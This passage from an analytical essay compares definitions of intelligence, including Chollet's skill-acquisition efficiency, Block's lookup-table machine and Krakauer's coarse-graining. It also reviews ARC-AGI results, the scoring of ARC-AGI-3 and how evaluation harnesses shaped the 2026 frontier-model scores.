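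The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right. Drexler remarks that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency covers only the first sense. An elderly mathematician who no longer picks up new subjects but still solves hard problems in her own would score poorly on it, yet most people would still call her intelligent.

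### Is pre-training priors or experience?

Applying this definition to a language model requires deciding when its training starts. If it starts when the finished model is given an unfamiliar puzzle, everything the model learned in pre-training counts as part of its priors. If it starts from the model's random initial parameters, all the text the model has been trained on counts as experience.

The choice matters even though the formula adds priors and experience together, because priors can never exceed 1, however much it took to acquire them, whereas experience also includes everything the system met and failed to absorb. If counting starts after the slow learner in the example has played its ten million games, it already has the complete solution, so its priors are 1 and its experience is 0. With the same generalisation difficulty, its intelligence score is 0.5, which matches the fast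 learner's and is 400,000 times its own earlier score, although the program has not changed.

One argument for treating pre-training as priors is that we do not count evolution as part of a child's experience. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) points out that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language, while a language model starts without that ability and trains on about a million times as much data. On this view, pre-training gives a model some of what evolution gave people, so a fair comparison starts when the model and the person meet a new task.

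On the other hand, training a language model looks much more like schooling than like evolution. The training text contains vocabulary, case law, worked solutions to puzzles and sometimes the test questions as well, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and contains none of these.

Some researchers have built models in which it is easier to tell a system's way of learning from its experience. *Learning to Learn a Language* describes a model pre-trained only on artificial sequences, each following its own randomly generated rules. The model could then learn to predict natural language from the text in its input. Its way of learning came fairly clearly from pre-training, and its experience from the text it read afterwards.

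In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) divided training into an "outer loop", which stands in for evolution, and an "inner loop", which stands in for one lifetime. The model inherited a "connectome" from the outer loop and then learned from 100 million tokens, roughly the scale of a child's exposure to language. It did as well as or better than two closely matched control models on language tasks and on similarity to human behaviour and brain data. Even here, counting only the 100 million tokens means choosing to treat the outer loop as priors.

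Ordinary pre-training gives a model both ways of learning and particular facts and answers, and nobody knows how to separate them precisely. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, partly avoids this problem by testing systems on problems their developers did not anticipate. This makes memorised answers less useful, but a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles still has an advantage over one that hasn't. It is probably safest to report a model's score together with the starting point used to calculate it, since the score means very little alone.

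### Goals taken as given

All three definitions take the goal as given. Legg and Hutter's environments come with rewards, and Chollet's tasks come with a way of scoring them. Yudkowsky uses the system's own preferences but measures only how well the system satisfies them, not how it arrived at them. So none of the definitions directly measures how well a system formulates problems. An agent may well have to ask good questions to earn its reward, but it would get the same credit for earning it without asking any.

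A reader of *Optimization* raised a similar objection, that optimising over a fixed set of states is fundamentally different from a process that also changes how the states are described. Yudkowsky replied that such a process is still finding new paths to the same goals. People who dig for geothermal energy to light their homes want what candle-makers wanted, but they use parts of nature that candle-makers didn't know about. This is a good answer when only the means are new, but it does not cover a mathematician who decides that a question nobody has asked is worth answering, because there was no earlier goal to measure that decision against.

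### One capacity or many

Adding up results from different environments or tasks makes sense only if they belong on one scale. Oldenburg and colleagues see Legg and Hutter's weights as a clear case of this realist assumption. Realists believe, and pluralists deny, that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover the process behind it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate that process.

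Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest, where animals have to steer by landmarks and go around obstacles. Pluralists conclude that no method is best overall and that each suits particular places. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, but implement the solution differently. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description observers impose afterwards, not a problem the ant has.

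The realists have a point about the shared problem, but that alone isn't enough to rank the ant against a person. Pluralists also face a problem, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another.

The best evidence for a single capacity comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance in every subject. According to Legg and Hutter, psychologists widely accept that the standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that it is stable over time and predicts academic success.

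But another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that such correlations can arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25. If all the abilities matter equally, the correlation between the two scores will be about 25/50, or 0.5. All the tests will then correlate with one another, and a statistical analysis will find a strong general factor, even though no single ability need be involved in every test. Since the correlations could arise either way, they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

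Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport are often good at others, so it is reasonable to speak of general fitness, but only across the kinds of things human bodies do. He thinks the same of human intelligence, so his definition requires a scope, and he disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every possible environment. This is a sensible middle position because it allows comparisons between systems within a range of tasks without assuming that one ranking holds for all tasks.

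A general capacity is harder to infer from test scores in AI systems than in people. Legg and Hutter note that IQ tests assume the person taking them is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering IQ questions, which is obviously true of people but may not be true of a computer. Test scores could also correlate across many language models because models with bigger training budgets tend to do better at most things. A general factor might therefore reflect how much their developers spent.

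### Measuring generality instead

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence, and defines generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution. This definition has the same form as Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the evaluator chooses the mix of tasks instead of weighting them by complexity. The evaluator can choose tasks that people care about, but has to defend the choice.

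They illustrate the proposal with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for performance across all three games and succeeds. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden quantity of "athletic intelligence" behind all three, and fails because the games make incompatible demands. The example shows that one can pursue generality without believing in a general capacity, but it doesn't rule out such a capacity, because they built the incompatibility into the example. Chollet's comparison with fitness suggests that human athletes do have a general capacity.

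Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models with the same average score can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose task difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. One model solves every task up to 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but the first is far more predictable. To capture this difference, they define generality as 1 divided by how widely a model's successes spread across the range of difficulty. The first model is twice as general as the second by this measure.

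However, a model that solved only the tasks below difficulty 1 would have a far smaller spread than either, so it would count as more general. A model that solved everything would count as the least general of all. The measure makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how much the model can do.

One argument against intelligence tests is that models' results on ARC-AGI do not closely match their human preference rankings or their results on practical tasks. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores, but it doesn't justify giving up Chollet's definition, which implies that a system's skill and intelligence can differ. Generality is useful for describing what a model can do, but it is a kind of capability, since two models that succeed at the same tasks would be equally general regardless of how they came to succeed.

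The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that language models are already artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under Chollet's approach and under a definition based on the psychology of human abilities. Under the latter, the models had plenty of knowledge but were very weak at storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and the verdicts may have changed because models have improved a lot since. But newer results could not settle which definition to use, because the definitions measure different things.

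| Definition | Chess engine such as Deep Blue | Pocket calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Very low, because it can only play chess | Very low, because it can only do sums | Probably much higher, but nobody can compute it |
| Yudkowsky: optimisation power | High in chess | About 33 bits for a product of two five-digit numbers | High on many tasks |
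| Yudkowsky: efficient cross-domain optimisation | Low, because it works in one domain | Low, despite its efficiency at sums | Broad, but its efficiency depends on whether training counts as a cost |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Practically none, because its programmers supplied the skill | None, because it learns nothing | Depends on whether pre-training counts as priors or experience |
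| Dhar and colleagues: expected performance over a mix of tasks | Low on any broad mix | Low on any broad mix | High on a broad mix of text-based tasks |

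## The claim that AI is capable but not intelligent

People who call AI capable but not intelligent usually object to how it gets its results. Ada Lovelace made an early version of this objection in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) recounts Alan Turing's later reply that machines often took him by surprise. Lovelace's remark fits Deep Blue fairly well, since its programmers supplied its knowledge of chess, but it fits language models less well, because developers train a model and then find out what it can do.

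Before computers beat the best players, many people took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people largely gave up this test once programs could win by mechanically exploring possible moves. It was easy to call Deep Blue unintelligent because it could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Language models can do a very wide range of tasks, so the same complaint doesn't work against them. Recent critics argue instead that a system can do many kinds of tasks without being intelligent.

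### "More with more" and "more with less"

Krakauer and colleagues compare a pocket calculator with a gifted mathematician. Engineers gave the calculator many efficient procedures, but it cannot see an analogy between two of them or modify one to do a new job. The mathematician, they write, is often rather bad at calculating and is not just a huge collection of calculators. They describe the mathematician as doing "more with less", which means explaining more and more with a small set of basic ideas. A system does "more with more" if it needs new ideas for each new thing it explains.

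Their main example of "more with less" is the inverse-square law. Light from a small lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. At three times the distance, the same light covers nine times the area, so it is one-ninth as bright. The same law describes gravity, electric force and sound. Someone who understands why it holds can easily adapt it to ripples on a pond without learning a separate rule. Ripples spread around a circle, whose circumference grows only in proportion to its radius, so at three times the distance their energy is a third as concentrated (ignoring friction).

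Krakauer and colleagues call this kind of idea a coarse-graining, because it replaces many details with a few quantities that still predict what will happen. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems.

Tao expressed a similar view in a December 2025 post, doubting that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence. What he called "general cleverness" may rely on chance or brute force, be fallible, and amount to tricks from the training data. It can still succeed at more and more tasks if strict checking filters out the failures. He compared it to a magic trick, which is less impressive once you know how it works. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but he thinks they are much less closely linked in AI.

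He and Tanya Klowden took a more open position in 2026. They would still hesitate to call AI's help with deep conjectures genuinely intelligent thought. But they also suggested a "Copernican" view, in which human intelligence is one kind among several, much as the Earth is one planet among many. (They wrote that a fully autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures, which is no longer true.)

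The argument has three premises:

1. Many special-purpose mechanisms can together give a system wide capability.
2. Intelligence consists in reusing a few general ideas economically.
3. The evidence shows that language models have wide capability, but not that they reuse a few general ideas.

If all three are true, nobody has yet shown that language models are intelligent, though they might still be. Krakauer and colleagues mostly keep to this weaker conclusion and call intelligence an "unproven" feature of language models, although they also see little reason to expect it from systems that developers train to do well on benchmarks.

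### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that is capable without being intelligent. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and store those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new message, matching the whole conversation so far. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can talk sensibly about anything for an hour.

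Block compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess. Block added that the argument does not depend on copying. If the same table of conversations had come about by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be looking things up.

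McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disagreed. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table that gave the same answers. McDermott argued that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we had granted the program. This seems too generous, because although people needed skill to calculate the old printed tables of logarithms, a reader could look up a logarithm without that skill.

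Block's example therefore supports the first premise, at least in principle. It is much less clear how far it applies to a machine that someone could build.

### The size of the table

Suppose the table has to cover exchanges of only 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, and there are 50,000 possible tokens at each position. Since 50,000 is about 10^4.7, the number of possible exchanges is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

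The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The table can be made smaller by leaving out the machine's lines, which follow from what the person has typed. If each side contributes 50 tokens, that leaves 10^235 entries. If only ten of the 50,000 tokens would make sense at any point, it leaves 10^50, which is about the number of atoms in the Earth. These figures cover only a few sentences, and doubling the length of the exchange squares the number of entries. Block estimated 10^1,500 stored conversations for an hour of conversation, and McDermott's estimate has more than 17,000 digits.

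Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That is a good answer to someone who holds the definition, but it doesn't help us judge a real system. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot hold a separate entry for more than a tiny fraction of possible exchanges. It must compress, using the same parameters to handle many different inputs. We therefore can't call it unintelligent just because Block's machine is.

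But a system can compress a lot without being intelligent. McDermott gives the example of a person who tells the machine that their name is Pradeep and later asks it to recall the name. The full table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one. This removes many branches, but nobody would call the program intelligent because of it. McDermott thought that tricks like this would barely shrink the table, and that getting it down to a practical size would take serious research on knowledge and language.

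Choi proposes that a system memorises if its description has to grow as it covers more cases, and that it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them. A multiplication table needs about 100 times as many entries each time the numbers gain a digit, whereas the rules of long multiplication stay the same length. On this definition, a short program that multiplies numbers of any size knows multiplication, but Krakauer and colleagues would class that program with the calculator. Choi's definition separates memorising from calculating, so it doesn't give them the distinction they want between calculating and intelligence.

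The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass for a person in conversation without understanding anything. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a reply from some of Searle's critics. They accepted that this would be true of a giant lookup table, but argued that if a compact, efficient program could do the same, the only explanation would be that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, since it would mean that two programs with exactly the same behaviour could differ in whether they had a mind because one was exponentially larger.

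Block considered a rule that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth in the resources it needs. He objected that human brains might fail the rule too, if they only delay the growth for the length of a human life. He thought his machine lacked some "richness" of processing but admitted he could not say much about what this was. The size of the table rules out pure lookup, but nobody has established how much compression is enough for intelligence.

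### Brute force with unlimited time

A system can also make up for a lack of intelligence with time. If there is a verifier, a program can generate every possible answer in turn until one passes. It could prove any provable theorem this way without studying mathematics. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show that if time doesn't matter, brute force achieves the best possible results without learning, so such a system would learn only to save time.

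They build on a result by Leonid Levin from 1973. Suppose that the best special-purpose program for a task is ℓ bits long and solves it in time *T*. A universal solver, which knows nothing about the task in advance, can solve it in at most

2^ℓ × T

For a 100-bit program that runs in a microsecond, this limit is about three million times the age of the universe. If training has given the solver pieces it can reuse, so that it needs only another 40 bits to specify the program, the limit falls to about 13 days. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up from training is a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. In this example, I is 60.

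They warn that as models and available computing power grow, developers could produce "savants" that score increasingly well while relying less and less on insight. They would therefore measure success per unit of time or computation, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of efficient optimisation. But how much weight time should get depends on the task. Soatto notes in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* that the relevant scale is milliseconds for automated trading and centuries for scientific discovery.

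The theorem describes what happens with unlimited resources, which real systems don't come close to having. Random guessing has almost no chance of finding even a very short proof, so a model that finds a long one in a few thousand attempts must have learned a great deal. The theorem still shows that a high score is weak evidence of learning unless we know how much computation was used to get it. It applies only where there is a verifier, so it has little bearing on tasks in which the system must work out for itself what counts as success.

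### Does intelligence have to be economical?

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Krakauer and colleagues write that compact solutions are the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". People can hold only a few things in mind at once, read slowly and forget much of what they learn, so they need short theories. A machine that can store and quickly find a million special rules may not need them. On this view, people use compact solutions to cope with their limits, and a machine without those limits should not have to produce such solutions to count as intelligent.

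This would be a good objection if the only point of economy were to save effort, but general ideas also cover cases that nobody has stored. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 cannot give you 13 × 12. Any system that meets new cases therefore has some use for general ideas, however much memory it has.

A system may need more than a few methods to solve new problems quickly, though. Achille and Soatto prove that the speed-up from training is limited by the complexity of the process that generated the data. If the world were very simple, there would be little to learn from it. They conclude that a solver should keep as much as it can from its training, because a detail that was irrelevant then may help with a later problem. If they are right, a system could be quick at new problems because it has many methods, which sounds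 more like "more with more".

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) argues that human intelligence is mostly like this too. He cites an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along different roads. They then tried to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory task and participants got no hint that it was relevant, only three of 15 found the solution, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the analogy.

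Experts don't transfer their skills well either. One study found no correlation between surgeons' years of practice and their performance on a keyhole surgery simulator. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov also describes a 1998 match in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent both used computers to calculate tactics. Kasparov had beaten the same man 4–0 a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. Kilov takes this to show that Kasparov's superiority had rested mainly on recognising patterns and calculating quickly, and it would be absurd to conclude that his chess was not intelligent.

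Kilov concludes that a vast collection of specialised AI modules, an "archipelago of experts", would count as general intelligence even if no common principles united them. He accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of doing more with less, but thinks such cases are rare and may owe a lot to luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, some will get at least 15 heads without any special skill. (He puts the number at about ten. It is actually about 200, which helps his argument.)

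His evidence makes it hard to require constant, effortless analogy of a machine when most people don't manage it. But the tumour experiment also supports the other side. When Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of the solution in another. Most people could apply the idea once they knew it was relevant, which a lookup table could not do unless someone had stored the answer. The studies of experts also leave out how they became experts. A surgeon who does badly on a new simulator can improve with practice, whereas a collection of separate skills is no help with a new kind of task until someone adds the skill it needs. Chollet's idea of intelligence is close to how quickly a system can acquire such skills for itself.

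Kilov's evidence therefore weakens the second premise without refuting it. Reusing general ideas seems to be an important part of human intelligence, but people also rely on large stores of specialized knowledge, and we don't usually call that part of their thinking unintelligent.

### The evidence about language models

The third premise depends on what happens inside language models. Krakauer and colleagues think that behaviour alone cannot show whether it is true, because a model might succeed by memorising similar examples or by using shortcuts that don't generalise. They cite researchers at Anthropic who found that even a fairly simple response had an enormously complicated set of causes inside the model. This is some evidence against economy, but how complicated a system appears depends on the level of description. A neuron-by-neuron account of a mathematician's brain would also be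 enormously complicated. Their argument depends on whether a simpler description exists that still predicts what the system will do, and whether the system uses it.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible example of coarse-graining in OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a coarse-graining because the state of the board sums up everything about the past moves that matters for the next one. But a later study claimed that the model had something closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that it used its representation of the board to predict moves. They also mention language models that could predict how mathematical systems would change over time without special training for it. They call the evidence incomplete, which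 is fair, but that also means it can't show that these models lack intelligence.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models which compress text better also score higher on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, and that the relationship is roughly linear. But the paper measured intelligence by average test score, so this is evidence that compression goes with capability. Krakauer and colleagues also care about how economical the mechanism is, and a model can compress text very well while being enormous.

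The training text also complicates the question because it already contains many economical ideas. A model doesn't have to discover the inverse-square law, because thousands of textbooks state it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the more information about the world there is in language, the less surprising a model's abilities become. This is a good reason not to credit the model with discovering the law, but not to deny that it can reuse it, since nearly every physicist learned it from a textbook too. Experiments on concepts have to test whether models can apply ideas like this to unfamiliar cases or form new ones.

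Critics often point to mistakes no person would make, such as an image classifier confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such mistakes prove little by themselves. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and worse at others, in combinations we are not used to. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a creature that wasn't fooled, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

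Block would agree that an unfamiliar way of thinking can be intelligent. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking up the response, is not intelligent.

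So strange mistakes are poor evidence for the third premise. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. Krakauer and colleagues could therefore accept their whole description of AI's unusual profile and still call it a profile of capabilities rather than intelligence.

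### Whether the standard keeps moving

Critics of the argument also complain that people change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly said that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. People stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence after computers mastered it, and Klowden and Tao say that the same has happened to the Turing test now that language models can effectively pass it. They warn of a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which people defend a shrinking list of things that only humans can do.

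Some of these changes were reasonable. Deep Blue could play chess without the other abilities that usually go with it in people, so chess was a worse test of intelligence than people had thought. It would be unreasonable to choose a new test only because machines still fail it.

The demand to know how a machine gets its answers arose decades before any machine could hold a convincing conversation. McDermott traces the lookup-table argument to a remark by McCarthy in 1956, and notes that Shannon and McCarthy wrote in the same year that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

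The demand for economy is easier to change after the fact, because Krakauer and colleagues don't specify how few ideas would be few enough, and a critic could always ask for fewer. To prevent this, they would have to state in advance what result would change their minds. Kilov, who rejects their account of intelligence, thinks it at least makes the standard visible. The account suggests things researchers could measure, such as how many examples a system needs and whether it can carry an idea over to a different kind of task with only a small change.

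## Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently: the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, has tried to turn this idea into a test with a standard set in advance. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the latest version when it can learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people need. In November 2026 a language model got a full score.

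### Coloured grids

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, consist of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Suppose the first grids contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grids, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others are unchanged. In one pair the biggest outline has a gap and stays empty, so the rule can't be "fill the biggest". The solver then gets a new grid with different outlines and has to produce every cell of the answer.

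The design follows Chollet's definition closely. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the puzzles rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. The solver gets only a handful of examples for each puzzle, and memorised answers do not help because every puzzle has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires solvers to combine several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

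The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse at first. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that OpenAI's models had improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The reasoning model o3, which had been trained on the public puzzles, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed top scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

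These scores may partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. In remarks to Fast Company quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet described this tactic as "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of digits without explaining which digit meant which colour. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had therefore probably been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data, but the test didn't measure how much that raised its score.

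### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Models are told to win, but neither they nor human testers are told the rules or what counts as winning.

In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another applies paint. A target pattern appears in the top left corner. The player has to discover that the container's position determines which side gets the paint, and guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of 11 first-time players finished all six levels, while two never got past the second.

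With the grid puzzles, everyone gets the same examples, so the score shows only whether a system found the rule. In the games a player chooses how much to explore, and ARC Prize can measure how much experience it needed. If a first-time human player typically finishes a level in *h* actions and an AI takes *a*, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline *h* is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished. If *h* is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. But to save money, ARC Prize stops a frontier model at five times the baseline, so a model that needed 100 actions would get 0%.

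Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth would score

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 54%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 15/21 or about 71%. This stops a system from making up for unfinished levels with extra credit on the others. The overall score is the average across all games.

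Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, so the score doesn't account for computation, and neither does Chollet's definition.

The forum user momom2 objected that this method guarantees high scores for people and low ones for AI, because ARC Prize keeps only games that at least two of about ten testers can finish, and takes the baseline from the people who succeeded. The objection has some merit, since only two of 14 people reached the end of one public game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. The early contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI was therefore misleading, and a full score is harder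 to get than "human level" suggests.

### From below 1% to a full score

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. It now uses two kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward a model's visible notes but not its hidden reasoning. The "provider adapter" also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

| Test date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
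|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2's 100% score under 17 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a lower score for the model on the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

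In May, when scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize examined why models were failing. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI tools compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was that a model saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by the fourth step that one key turned the container, and by the sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target and scored zero.

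The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 played cd82 as if it were about falling sand or flooding areas with colour, and took another game for Breakout. A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

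ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to any theory. In both cases, the model failed to find a few rules that explain the whole game. Krakauer and colleagues would expect roughly this from a system with many learned patterns and few general ideas.

GPT-6 Astra did much better at this. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how the model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record details such as the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. At maximum reasoning effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. This was true of brute-force methods, but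 frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics.

### What the harness contributes

Astra's two scores in September were 37 points apart, so it matters what the adapter did. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

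OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

This complaint seems fair. Nobody makes human testers forget their reasoning after each move, and Firestone's advice on comparing people with machines would be to remove such a handicap. The handicap also makes the May review harder to interpret, since a model that loses its earlier reasoning might well fail to carry a lesson from one level to the next. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down, which a truly general system should be able to do. The standard harness also puts every company's model under the same conditions.

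TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further and attributes the high score to the software. It cites Astra's score of 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", which is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. But the adapter contains no information about the games and only preserves or condenses what happened in them. With very similar settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models. TNW is right, though, that many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

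Some harnesses contribute much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program's predictions against past moves, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% with this harness, compared with 13.3% on the same public games with the official one. Part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher setting and keeping the better result. People devised the method of learning that the harness supplied, so some of the credit should go to them.

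Astra could build similar tools for itself. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze-like game, then others to deal with combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its software together.

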